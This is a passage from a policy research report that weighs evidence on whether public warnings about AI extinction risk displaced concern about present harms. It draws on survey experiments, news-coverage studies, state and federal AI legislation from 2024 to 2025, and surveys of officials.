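|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
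| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the distraction claim were true of the public, they should also have become less concerned about immediate harms. In six of the seven estimates, concern about immediate harms rose instead, although only the increase in Study 1 is statistically significant after the adjustment. This is slightly better evidence for complementarity than for displacement, but it isn't strong evidence for either.

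The exception came in Study 2 and deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted P-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This fits Jecker and colleagues' argument that talk of annihilation makes other harms seem trivial. If anything, the same participants thought immediate harms more likely, so they may have seen biased hiring software, for example, as a more probable but smaller problem.

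Study 3, which had more participants, didn't repeat this result. Its estimate for impact was slightly positive, and a rough calculation from the published P-value gives a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely in that study. The result in Study 2 may have been a fluke. But Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement in each category, whereas people in Study 2 rated only one. I trust Study 3 more, but I would still like someone to run Study 2 again in Britain.

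People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This may be partly because the question covered only the next ten years, so somebody who expects a catastrophe in 30 years would rate it as unlikely. Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally. Few people can think that the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software, so the impact ratings probably don't reflect how people would compare the two if they had to.

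### What the experiments leave open

The biggest limit is that participants rated each danger separately, without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank AI's risks, invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, asked about their support for AI policies. These answers come closer to a choice, and a fall in the ranking of present harms could show displacement that separate ratings miss. The main article lists these questions but gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

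A Reuters/Ipsos poll published in mid-May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity (Meyer 2023, *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*). By February 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably seen many such warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people already familiar with the idea. If the warnings had displaced some concern about present harms in 2023, they would have done so in the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

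Study 3's failure to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, but the study was large enough to limit how big the effect could be. Based on the published figures, existential headlines are unlikely to have lowered any of its ten-point ratings of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points. So one brief exposure probably doesn't make Americans much less concerned about present harms. Repeated exposure could reduce concern more, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting. But anyone who thinks the public has been distracted needs to explain why months of coverage would reduce concern when one exposure apparently doesn't.

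Emma Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

In 2023, Arvind Narayanan accused people of using long-term fears to divert attention from present harms. When the paper came out, he said he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the study, quotes him as saying he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons. He distinguished between distracting individuals, which the experiments tested, and distracting the coalitions that lobby for policies, and he didn't think the second had happened either. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often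 benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, although they were generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind is some evidence against the argument, but he supported it with examples rather than measurements.

The blogger also makes the reverse claim, that worries about AI ethics have drawn attention away from extinction risk. The blogger writes that these worries had made the word "safety" so unwelcome in the Trump administration that people warning of extinction struggled to get a hearing. The post supports this claim no better than the original critics supported theirs. As one commenter pointed out, a finding that fear of extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms leaves open whether concern about present harms reduces fear of extinction.

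### How much of the news is about extinction

If newspapers had become preoccupied with extinction, the public might be learning less about bias, even while remaining as worried about it as ever. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the largest study of this question, found that existential risk made up a small part of the coverage. The researchers collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, then used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out those that described harm from AI and sort the harms into categories. This left 16,312 articles from 157 news outlets in 27 countries.

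| Type of risk | Share of articles worldwide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance on AI, damage to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
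| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

The shares add up to about 115% because one article can describe several harms. The pattern was similar in North America, where 50.9% of the articles covered societal risks and 6.7% covered existential ones. European and Middle Eastern outlets gave existential risk the most coverage, at 9.0%. Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

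The 51% and 7% figures compare a very broad category, societal risks, with a narrow one, existential risk. Societal risks include everything from unemployment to unstable financial markets. The critics of 2023 were more concerned with discrimination and surveillance, where the gap is much smaller. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0% of the articles, and privacy in 13.6%. Existential risk appeared in a little over half as many articles as discrimination, and in nearly four times as many as environmental damage, which some critics count among AI's most neglected harms.

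Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o's sorting against 1,060 harms that they had classified by hand, and it scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. They kept only the six of 12 categories in which it identified at least 70% of the cases. Paywalls and dead links also prevented them from downloading about three-quarters of the articles they tried to collect. Readers of free websites may see a different mix of stories than subscribers do, and subscribers probably include many officials.

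The result also depends heavily on how articles are categorized. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study of news from the same period, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries using a list of risks developed at MIT. That list has no separate category for existential risk. Extinction and loss of control come under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, while discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20.2%. The safety category also includes chatbots with weak safeguards, so the similar percentages don't show that the press gives existential risk and present harms equal coverage. Left-leaning outlets in the study mostly wrote about such faults, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction.

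Neither study can show whether coverage of extinction displaced other stories. Both combine nearly three years of articles, so a burst of stories in May and June 2023 would hardly affect the totals. Detecting displacement would require checking week by week whether the number of stories about bias dropped when extinction was in the news. Each article also counts once in both studies, whether it is a front-page interview with Hinton or a short item on page 20. The studies do refute the idea that the press wrote about little except extinction.

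*From Paperclips to Bombs* analyzed posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discussed existential risk from AI long before most newspapers did. After ChatGPT came out, the discussion shifted from theoretical dangers toward tangible ones, and it shifted again, though less, after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about the whole range of risks instead of splitting into camps. This suggests that interest in one danger needn't displace interest in another. However, tangible dangers are not necessarily present harms. The bombs in the title, for example, are closer to what a frontier-safety measure would address than to biased hiring.

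### What would move people to act

By 2025 some people who feared extinction had concluded that talking about it was a poor way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared several years of Google searches. Interest in "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and was otherwise very low. The Bletchley summit had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and the lawsuit that followed. Searches for "AI suicide" then rose sharply, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

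Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly that month, which Trippenbach and colleagues attributed to the suicide coverage. If they are right, coverage of a present harm drew attention to existential risk, an effect that hardly anyone had been arguing about. But they inferred this from comparing lines on a graph, and they acknowledged that search data is volatile and a limited measure of public concern.

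They then wrote 18 campaign messages and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. People therefore had to choose between messages, which the rating scales in the Zurich experiments did not require.

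Of the six themes, jobs came first, children were also near the top, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24 and last or second-to-last in most other groups, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

The results don't divide neatly into present and future dangers. Inequality, a present problem, did badly, while weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Many people who worry about jobs are also thinking about losses that haven't happened yet. The successful themes all involve harms that people can easily imagine happening to their own families. The six themes didn't include biased algorithms or surveillance, so the test doesn't show whether the harms that most concerned the critics of 2023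 would mobilize anyone.

Three messages per theme is also very few. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that without it the theme would have scored about zero, the middle of the scale. Better wording might have helped existential risk too. Trippenbach and colleagues work for groups that want to mobilize the public about AI, and they expected extinction to do badly. Other researchers should therefore repeat the test with messages written by people who expect extinction to do well.

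An unpopular message is unlikely to take much public attention away from other issues, so the test's result is consistent with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. But the test didn't measure displacement, because everybody chose from the same set of messages and nobody checked whether hearing about extinction made people less willing to act on jobs. A better study would combine the two designs by giving half the participants a week of extinction stories and then asking everyone to choose. It would still leave out officials, who can be persuaded in private by a warning that doesn't interest most voters.

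The public's lack of interest in extinction also gives campaigners who fear it a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, then using the resulting pressure to push for independent audits, safety testing before release and liability for developers, which they hope would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that legislators might stop at a shallow measure, such as an age limit for chatbots. A critic might object to using a child's death to recruit support for another cause. Still, if campaigners follow this advice, some of the money and effort devoted to preventing extinction will go into publicizing AI's present harms.

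## Laws passed, vetoed and withdrawn from late 2024 to 2025

From late 2024, governors had to sign or veto AI bills, and new governments had to decide which of their predecessors' policies to keep. If fear of extinction was weakening protection against present harms, rules on frontier models should have survived where rules on bias, deepfakes and automated management did not. That happened in a few places. In California, though, a bill's cost to companies was a better predictor of whether it became law than the danger it addressed.

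### California's signatures and vetoes

California state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have turned the warnings of 2023 into costly duties for AI companies. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have made companies test them for safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have needed a way to switch their models off and would have had to file safety plans with the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

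Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law about only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models" might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments" or for "critical decision-making". Critics of existential-risk talk had wanted regulators to examine these uses. He added that in the previous 30 days he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". Three of them, from mid-September, dealt with deceptive election content. A federal judge blocked a California law on election deepfakes in October 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025).

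In 2024, Newsom accepted several provisions on present harms and rejected the main frontier-safety measure. But broad protection against present harms also fared poorly. AB 2930, a California bill on high-risk uses of AI, failed to advance that year even after heavy amendment, according to BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies.

SB 1047 also tested how companies that had warned of extinction would react to an expensive law about it. Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement, but OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). This fits Calo's suspicion that companies like talking about extinction because it costs them little. It doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead, as a sincere company might. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter and owned an AI company, supported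 the bill. Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* lists Anthropic among the companies that lobbied against it, but by August 2024 Anthropic had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

A year later the results were reversed. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a law on frontier models. On 13 October he vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have:

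- made employers tell workers and applicants when software helped to make decisions about them;
- stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire anyone;
- banned the use of software to infer a worker's race, religion or other protected status.

These two decisions are the best Californian evidence for the distraction claim. They are also hard to reconcile with what Newsom wrote in 2024. SB 53 applies mainly to the largest developers, a narrow scope he had criticized then, while SB 7 dealt with critical decisions about people's lives.

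The difference in cost explains the reversal better. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down. The leading laboratories were already publishing safety plans, so the publication requirement mostly obliged them to continue. SB 7 would have affected any employer in the state that used such software, as business groups pointed out. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, asked Newsom to veto the bill, saying it would "hinder innovation" and create "untenable compliance burdens". In *Veto Request*, Choi (2025), a Republican state senator, complained that the bill targeted businesses of all sizes and even low-risk software.

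Newsom gave similar reasons. In his veto message, quoted in National Law Review's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers to Provide Notice* (2025), he called the restrictions "overly broad" and objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also wanted to see how well two new sets of state regulations worked before adding a law. One set, in force since 1 October 2025, prohibits employers from using automated systems to discriminate. The other covers businesses' use of automated decision-making from January 2027, and Newsom noted that it would address how employers notify employees about such systems. The veto left California's workers without SB 7's ban on disciplining or firing people by software alone.

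Supporters of frontier rules did not abandon the workers' bill either. The state labor federation sponsored SB 7, and the California Legislature's analysis shows that it passed by 28 votes to 9 in the Senate and 45 to 17 in the Assembly, with Wiener voting for it. The legislature passed both bills, so if one displaced the other, it was through Newsom's decisions as governor. Signing a famous AI law may have made it easier for him to disappoint the unions. In 2024, conversely, he had cited his laws on present harms when explaining his veto of a bill on catastrophic risk.

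Newsom's decisions on companion chatbots, programs that pose as friends or partners, followed the same pattern. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) describes two bills that reached him after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. He signed SB 243, which requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, to remind children every three hours to take a break, and to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless certain harms were unforeseeable. Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) concluded that he had largely sided with the technology groups that lobbied on the two bills.

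| Subject | Broader proposal | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | SB 1047: tests, a shutdown capability, liability. Vetoed in 2024 | SB 53: published plans, incident reports. Signed in 2025 |
| Companion chatbots | AB 1064: no chatbots for children if certain harms are foreseeable. Vetoed in 2025 | SB 243: disclosures, breaks, suicide procedures. Signed in 2025 |
| Decisions about workers | SB 7: notices, no dismissal by software alone. Vetoed in 2025 | Civil rights regulations against discriminatory software. In force since October 2025 |

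Newsom did sign some laws that were less comfortable for companies. Two weeks after approving SB 53, he approved AB 316, which prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law addresses a worry raised by Emily Bender and her co-authors, that talk of machines with wills of their own would let companies escape responsibility.

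### State laws by subject

States passed far more laws about present harms than about frontier models. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 AI laws enacted in 2025. Of these, 67 concern deepfakes, 28 put duties on private companies that develop or use AI, 22 deal only with government's own use, and 27 impose no duties. Only two of the 144, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are about frontier safety.

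MultiState tracks legislation for paying clients and defines "AI-related" broadly. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the count includes study groups, budget items, driverless cars and facial recognition. A law that sets up a task force therefore counts as much as SB 53. Other trackers use different definitions and get very different totals. The Transparency Coalition, for example, found only 73 AI laws in 2025. Totals can be compared over time only within a single tracker's figures, so the table lists each tracker separately.

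| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws, counted by MultiState | 99 | 144 |
| All AI laws, counted by the Center on Technology Policy | 107 | 159 |
| Deepfake laws | 57 in 2023 and 2024 together | 67 |
| Broad laws against discrimination by AI | 1 (Colorado) | 0 |
| Frontier-safety laws | 0 | 2 (California and New York) |

The 2024 total comes from *State Lawmakers Pass More Than 200 Tech Policy Laws in 2024*, by the Center on Technology Policy, a research group at New York University. The National Conference of State Legislatures compiled the earlier deepfake figure, reported in *With Congress stalled, state legislators have taken real action on AI deepfakes* (2024), and MultiState compiled the later one, so the two shouldn't be used to calculate a growth rate.

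Legislators remained interested in algorithmic discrimination, although the bottom two rows look like displacement. In a single year, states stopped passing broad laws against it and started passing laws on frontier models, but legislators still introduced broad discrimination bills, which failed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) surveyed that year's bills and found that 11.7% were about high-risk or automated decisions and 9.6% about employment, compared with 5.4% about AI safety and 2.9% about frontier models.

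In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues found that all of the dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination failed that year. They attribute this partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. They also see a wider retreat from comprehensive laws on privacy, cryptocurrency and children's online safety, where fear of extinction can hardly have mattered.

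Virginia came closest to joining Colorado, but its Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed the bill. Texas removed many of the duties its bill had originally placed on companies, then passed it as a law that forbids using AI to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, a system's unequal effects on different groups aren't enough to prove intent to discriminate. That makes the law much less useful against biased hiring software, whose makers seldom intend the bias.

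Colorado passed SB 205 in 2024 to make developers and users of high-risk AI take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with duties due to start in February 2026. In 2025, the bill's original sponsor proposed cutting back the duties on businesses that use AI, but legislators could not agree on how and instead postponed the law to June 2026. Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to recommend changes that would mitigate bias and also "facilitate innovation and economic growth".

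The dispute over SB 205 was about how much it would cost the businesses that had to obey it. Democrats controlled Colorado's legislature and governorship, so Republican hostility to anti-bias work can't fully explain the law's delay. The state also had not enacted a frontier AI law that might have replaced it.

### What Washington revoked and kept

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including both its instructions on civil rights and workers and its reporting duty for frontier developers. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) say in *Regulating AI* that the new administration regarded such policies as barriers to innovation. On 23 January, Trump signed a replacement order that called for AI free of ideological bias and told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order.

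The budget office's memo of 3 April 2025 still requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects on civil rights and privacy, provide human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal. But it omits the separate instruction in Biden's version to look for significant disparities between demographic groups and reduce them. That is a loss, because an agency can now meet the general requirements without making the comparison most likely to expose bias. Even so, agencies remain bound by the main rule, whereas frontier developers no longer have any general federal duty to report.

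In May 2025, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) calls it the only major federal law that squarely addresses AI. By that count, the only major AI law enacted federally in 2025 addressed a present harm rather than frontier risk.

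The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, is better evidence for the critics. It called for NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk guidance for companies. It also called for the government to keep evaluating frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Officials gave this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

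Here the government ranked severe risks above bias. But both the guidance and the tests were voluntary for developers, so neither the cut nor the surviving program changed what the law required of companies. The plan also threatened regulation in general. KPMG's *State Series* (2025) notes that the plan told agencies to revise or rescind rules that "may hinder AI development or deployment", and recommended considering a state's AI laws when awarding federal money.

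### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the announcement, the technology department said that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, particularly those with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Of the official statements from this period, this one comes closest to what the critics had predicted, because it gives the severity of other dangers as the reason for setting bias aside.

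But the institute dated from the Bletchley summit and had always mainly tested advanced models, so the new government was not converting a body that protected people from biased software. The institute would probably not have existed without the extinction warnings, so they had helped to make possible any research it did on bias. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, which suggests that it had been doing little work on bias. The change was a loss for those who had hoped that a well-funded public laboratory would later study discrimination.

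The announcement also gave the institute new work on present harms. A team set up with the Home Office was to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and the making of child abuse images, which suggests that the government was not thinking only about human extinction. The mention of free speech suggests a political motive as well. Nobody had proposed that the institute should police opinions, but American conservatives had been accusing European governments of censorship, and three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain the wording better than fear of rogue AI does, though the announcement does not mention such a motive.

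### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill. It would have applied to Colorado's law against AI discrimination and any future law like SB 53, so people worried about biased hiring and people worried about catastrophe had the same reason to oppose it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

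Brennen and colleagues believe that the push for a moratorium kick-started several efforts to regulate AI in states run by Democrats, including New York's RAISE Act on frontier models. The act's sponsors had introduced it in March, two months before the moratorium appeared, so the push could have helped it pass but didn't start it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. California's governor said that SB 53 filled a gap left by federal inaction (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

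A second attempt in Congress to override state AI laws failed late in the year, and in December Trump issued an executive order against those laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration has since defended its plans by attacking "woke" state laws, citing Colorado's act and the RAISE Act as examples. The label makes some sense for Colorado's act, which is a law against discrimination, but very little for the RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to write safety reports. The administration evidently saw the two laws as a single problem, even though many of their supporters regarded each other as rivals.

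### Which explanation fits

Each of the likely causes predicts a different pattern of cuts.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of extinction | Present-harm provisions of all kinds shrink, frontier-safety measures grow, and officials cite catastrophe as the reason | Britain's announcement, in part | Deepfake and chatbot laws multiplied; the federal reporting duty for frontier models ended |
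| Partisan opposition to anti-bias work | Rules on discrimination and misinformation go, while other present-harm provisions stay | The AI Action Plan; Texas; the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Democrats vetoed SB 7 and delayed Colorado's law |
| Industry lobbying | Costly duties fail whichever danger they address | SB 1047, SB 7, AB 1064, Colorado | Deleting words from voluntary guidance saves companies almost nothing |
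| Security priorities | Work on weapons and cyberattacks survives, whether or not it concerns extinction | The AI Action Plan; Britain | They have no bearing on software that fires workers |

Partisan opposition is the most convincing explanation for the federal cuts. In the same months, Trump ended DEI programs throughout the federal government, including in offices that had nothing to do with AI, so fear of extinction isn't needed to explain why his administration treated NIST's guidance the same way. Vice President J. D. Vance had also told the Paris summit in February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, which suggests that worry about catastrophe was not driving the administration's decisions.

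Frontier testing continued after the revocation because it served security. A government may want to know whether a model can help with a biological weapon without caring whether AI will ever escape human control. Still, the extinction warnings had helped create the British and American institutes that did the testing, and a security-minded government could use them. Work on bias had no comparable institution whose purpose the new administration shared. This could be a form of displacement that began in 2023, but only if officials would otherwise have built a similar body for present harms. Britain's record before the Bletchley summit gives little reason to think they would have.

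Lobbying fits the states best as an explanation for why AI bills failed. Companies also had a formal say through seats that AI bills set aside for them. Consumer Reports' *CR AI Policy Tracker* (2024) counted more of these seats for industry than for public-interest groups and warned that this might give companies disproportionate influence. Some bills failed for reasons other than money. Louisiana's governor vetoed two deepfake bills in 2024 on free-speech grounds, according to MultiState's *Dozens of AI Laws Go Into Effect*.

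Lobbying and displacement can also work together, and California's veto messages are not enough to rule that out. A governor who is willing to offend the technology industry only once or twice a year has to choose which bills to do it for. Signing SB 53 may have made Newsom less willing to sign SB 7, even though no lobbyist against SB 7 ever mentioned extinction. But SB 53 required little of the industry, and the loudest opponents of SB 7 were employers, most of whom will never train a frontier model, so it is not obvious that signing SB 53 made SB 7 much harder to sign.

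## What officials discussed when they discussed AI risk

If talk of extinction distracts officials, it probably does so before anyone signs or vetoes a bill, while officials are deciding what to study, what to say in debates and whom to meet. Researchers have examined parts of this process by reading committee reports, surveying town and county officials, sorting parliamentary speeches and sending legislators different emails. Much of their evidence concerns state and local officials in the United States, who are easier to study in large numbers than ministers.

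### What state committees wrote about

Many American states ask a committee to study AI before they legislate. Migineishvili and colleagues found 31 states with such a committee and analyzed the reports from the 18 that had published one. Vermont published its report in 2020, and California, New Mexico and Oklahoma published theirs in 2023. The other 14 reports came out in 2024 or later, so those committees had plenty of time to hear the extinction warnings.

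The researchers noted every risk that a committee mentioned, however briefly, and matched it to the MIT list of risks that Allaham and colleagues had used to sort news articles. That list draws on 65 research documents, so the researchers could also compare the committees with academics.

| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
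| AI that works worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 50% | 51% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 27% | 32% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
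| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

Of the 18 committees, eleven mentioned discrimination, eight mentioned privacy, and eight mentioned inequality or worse jobs. None mentioned an AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, the danger at the center of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so that danger can't have crowded the other subjects out of their reports.

The comparison with academics makes the committees look more neglectful than they were. The research documents are on MIT's list because they catalog the risks of AI, whereas a state committee may mainly want to know whether its agencies should buy chatbots. The researchers acknowledge this difference. But the zero in the bottom row doesn't depend on the comparison.

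The high figures for present harms may also overstate how much attention the committees gave them, because a passing mention counts as much as a chapter. Migineishvili and colleagues found most of the discussion of risk cursory. When committees wrote about biased algorithms, for example, they tended to recommend assessing the model, and seldom asked what to do if it had learned from decades of unequal policing or lending. Many of their recommendations were for more deliberation, data or committees.

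Some present harms hardly came up. Only three committees mentioned environmental damage, and the researchers criticized the reports for overlooking the low-paid workers who label data. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru had complained about the neglect of both subjects, but these reports never mention rogue AI, so fear of it is a poor explanation for the neglect here.

A committee's report is an incomplete guide to what a state's politicians care about. The extinction warnings had the most influence on legislation in California and New York, but a reader of these reports would not have learned that from them. California's report was among the 18, yet in 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk. New York, which passed the RAISE Act, was not among the 18.

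### The promise of AI as a competitor

The committees wrote more about AI's possible benefits to their states than about its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each of the 18 reports from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed benefits in each of nine areas, such as health and education, and did the same for risks. The highest possible total for an area was therefore 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. On agriculture, committees described better crop yields and more precise farming but no risks.

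Eleven committees gave economic growth as a reason for studying AI, and ten wanted to improve government services. New Jersey's task force rejected waiting until people understood generative AI better, because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". If anything drew these committees' attention away from present harms, it was more likely AI's potential benefits than fear of extinction.

But discussion of AI's benefits may not have displaced discussion of its present harms either. Fifteen of the 18 committees also gave responsible governance as a reason for their work, and a state that plans to use AI to decide who receives public assistance has a practical reason to ask whether the software is biased. Without enthusiasm for AI's benefits, some states might not have set up a committee to write about bias.

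National politicians show a similar preference when they talk about AI and jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for words related to AI and automation in each language narrowed these to 19,411. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work and recorded what each speaker wanted to do about it. The model correctly judged the relevance of 98% of the 538 speeches that a person had sorted as a check.

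| What speakers proposed | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Investment and help with adopting AI | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation for workers | 2.3% |

Even when officials discussed regulation, they mostly talked about topics other than software that manages workers. The largest topic was copyright and creative work, at 36.1%, followed by safeguards against job losses, at 27.2%. Algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight together made up only 13.0% of the regulatory talk, or under 3% of all responses. Algorithmic management is the subject of SB 7, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. The researchers treat these topic shares as exploratory because they came from software that grouped short summaries of the speeches.

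Politicians who saw AI as a threat to workers mostly proposed regulation, while those who saw it as an opportunity overwhelmingly proposed investment. Radical-left speakers described AI as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right speakers described it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs. Governing parties were more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties, so the politicians best placed to regulate algorithmic management were less inclined to do so.

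### Before and after the warnings

Surveys of similar officials before and after the spring of 2023 could show whether concern about present harms fell. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in April and May 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. They asked both groups the same questions about what AI would do between 2025 and 2050 and which policies would help.

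None of the officials' expectations about AI's effects changed significantly between the two years. With both years combined, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 48% expected fewer jobs. They were much less sure about bias and discrimination, where 21% said they didn't know what effect AI would have and another 28% chose the neutral answer.

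Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys. Most of the increase was among Republicans, who went from 43% to 68%, while Democrats went from 75% to 84%. This looks more like talk of extinction adding to concern about AI's present harms than displacing it, but support for specific protections, such as bias audits of hiring software, didn't change significantly. ChatGPT also came out between the surveys, and its release could explain the rise even if the extinction warnings had no effect.

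The second survey was also too early to capture the full effect of the warnings. It ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023, opening a week after Hinton's interview with CNN and nearly seven weeks after the date on the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May, about halfway through the survey, so some officials would have answered before the statement and the rest had at most three weeks to absorb it. The survey closed months before the Bletchley summit.

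The surveys could also have missed a small drop in concern. Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people each time, and each official saw only a little over half of the questions about AI's effects and a third of those about specific policies. They corrected for the large number of comparisons, which makes false positives less likely but real changes harder to detect. When they handled "don't know" answers differently, 21 more results became statistically significant, so some of their findings of no difference depend on how those answers are handled.

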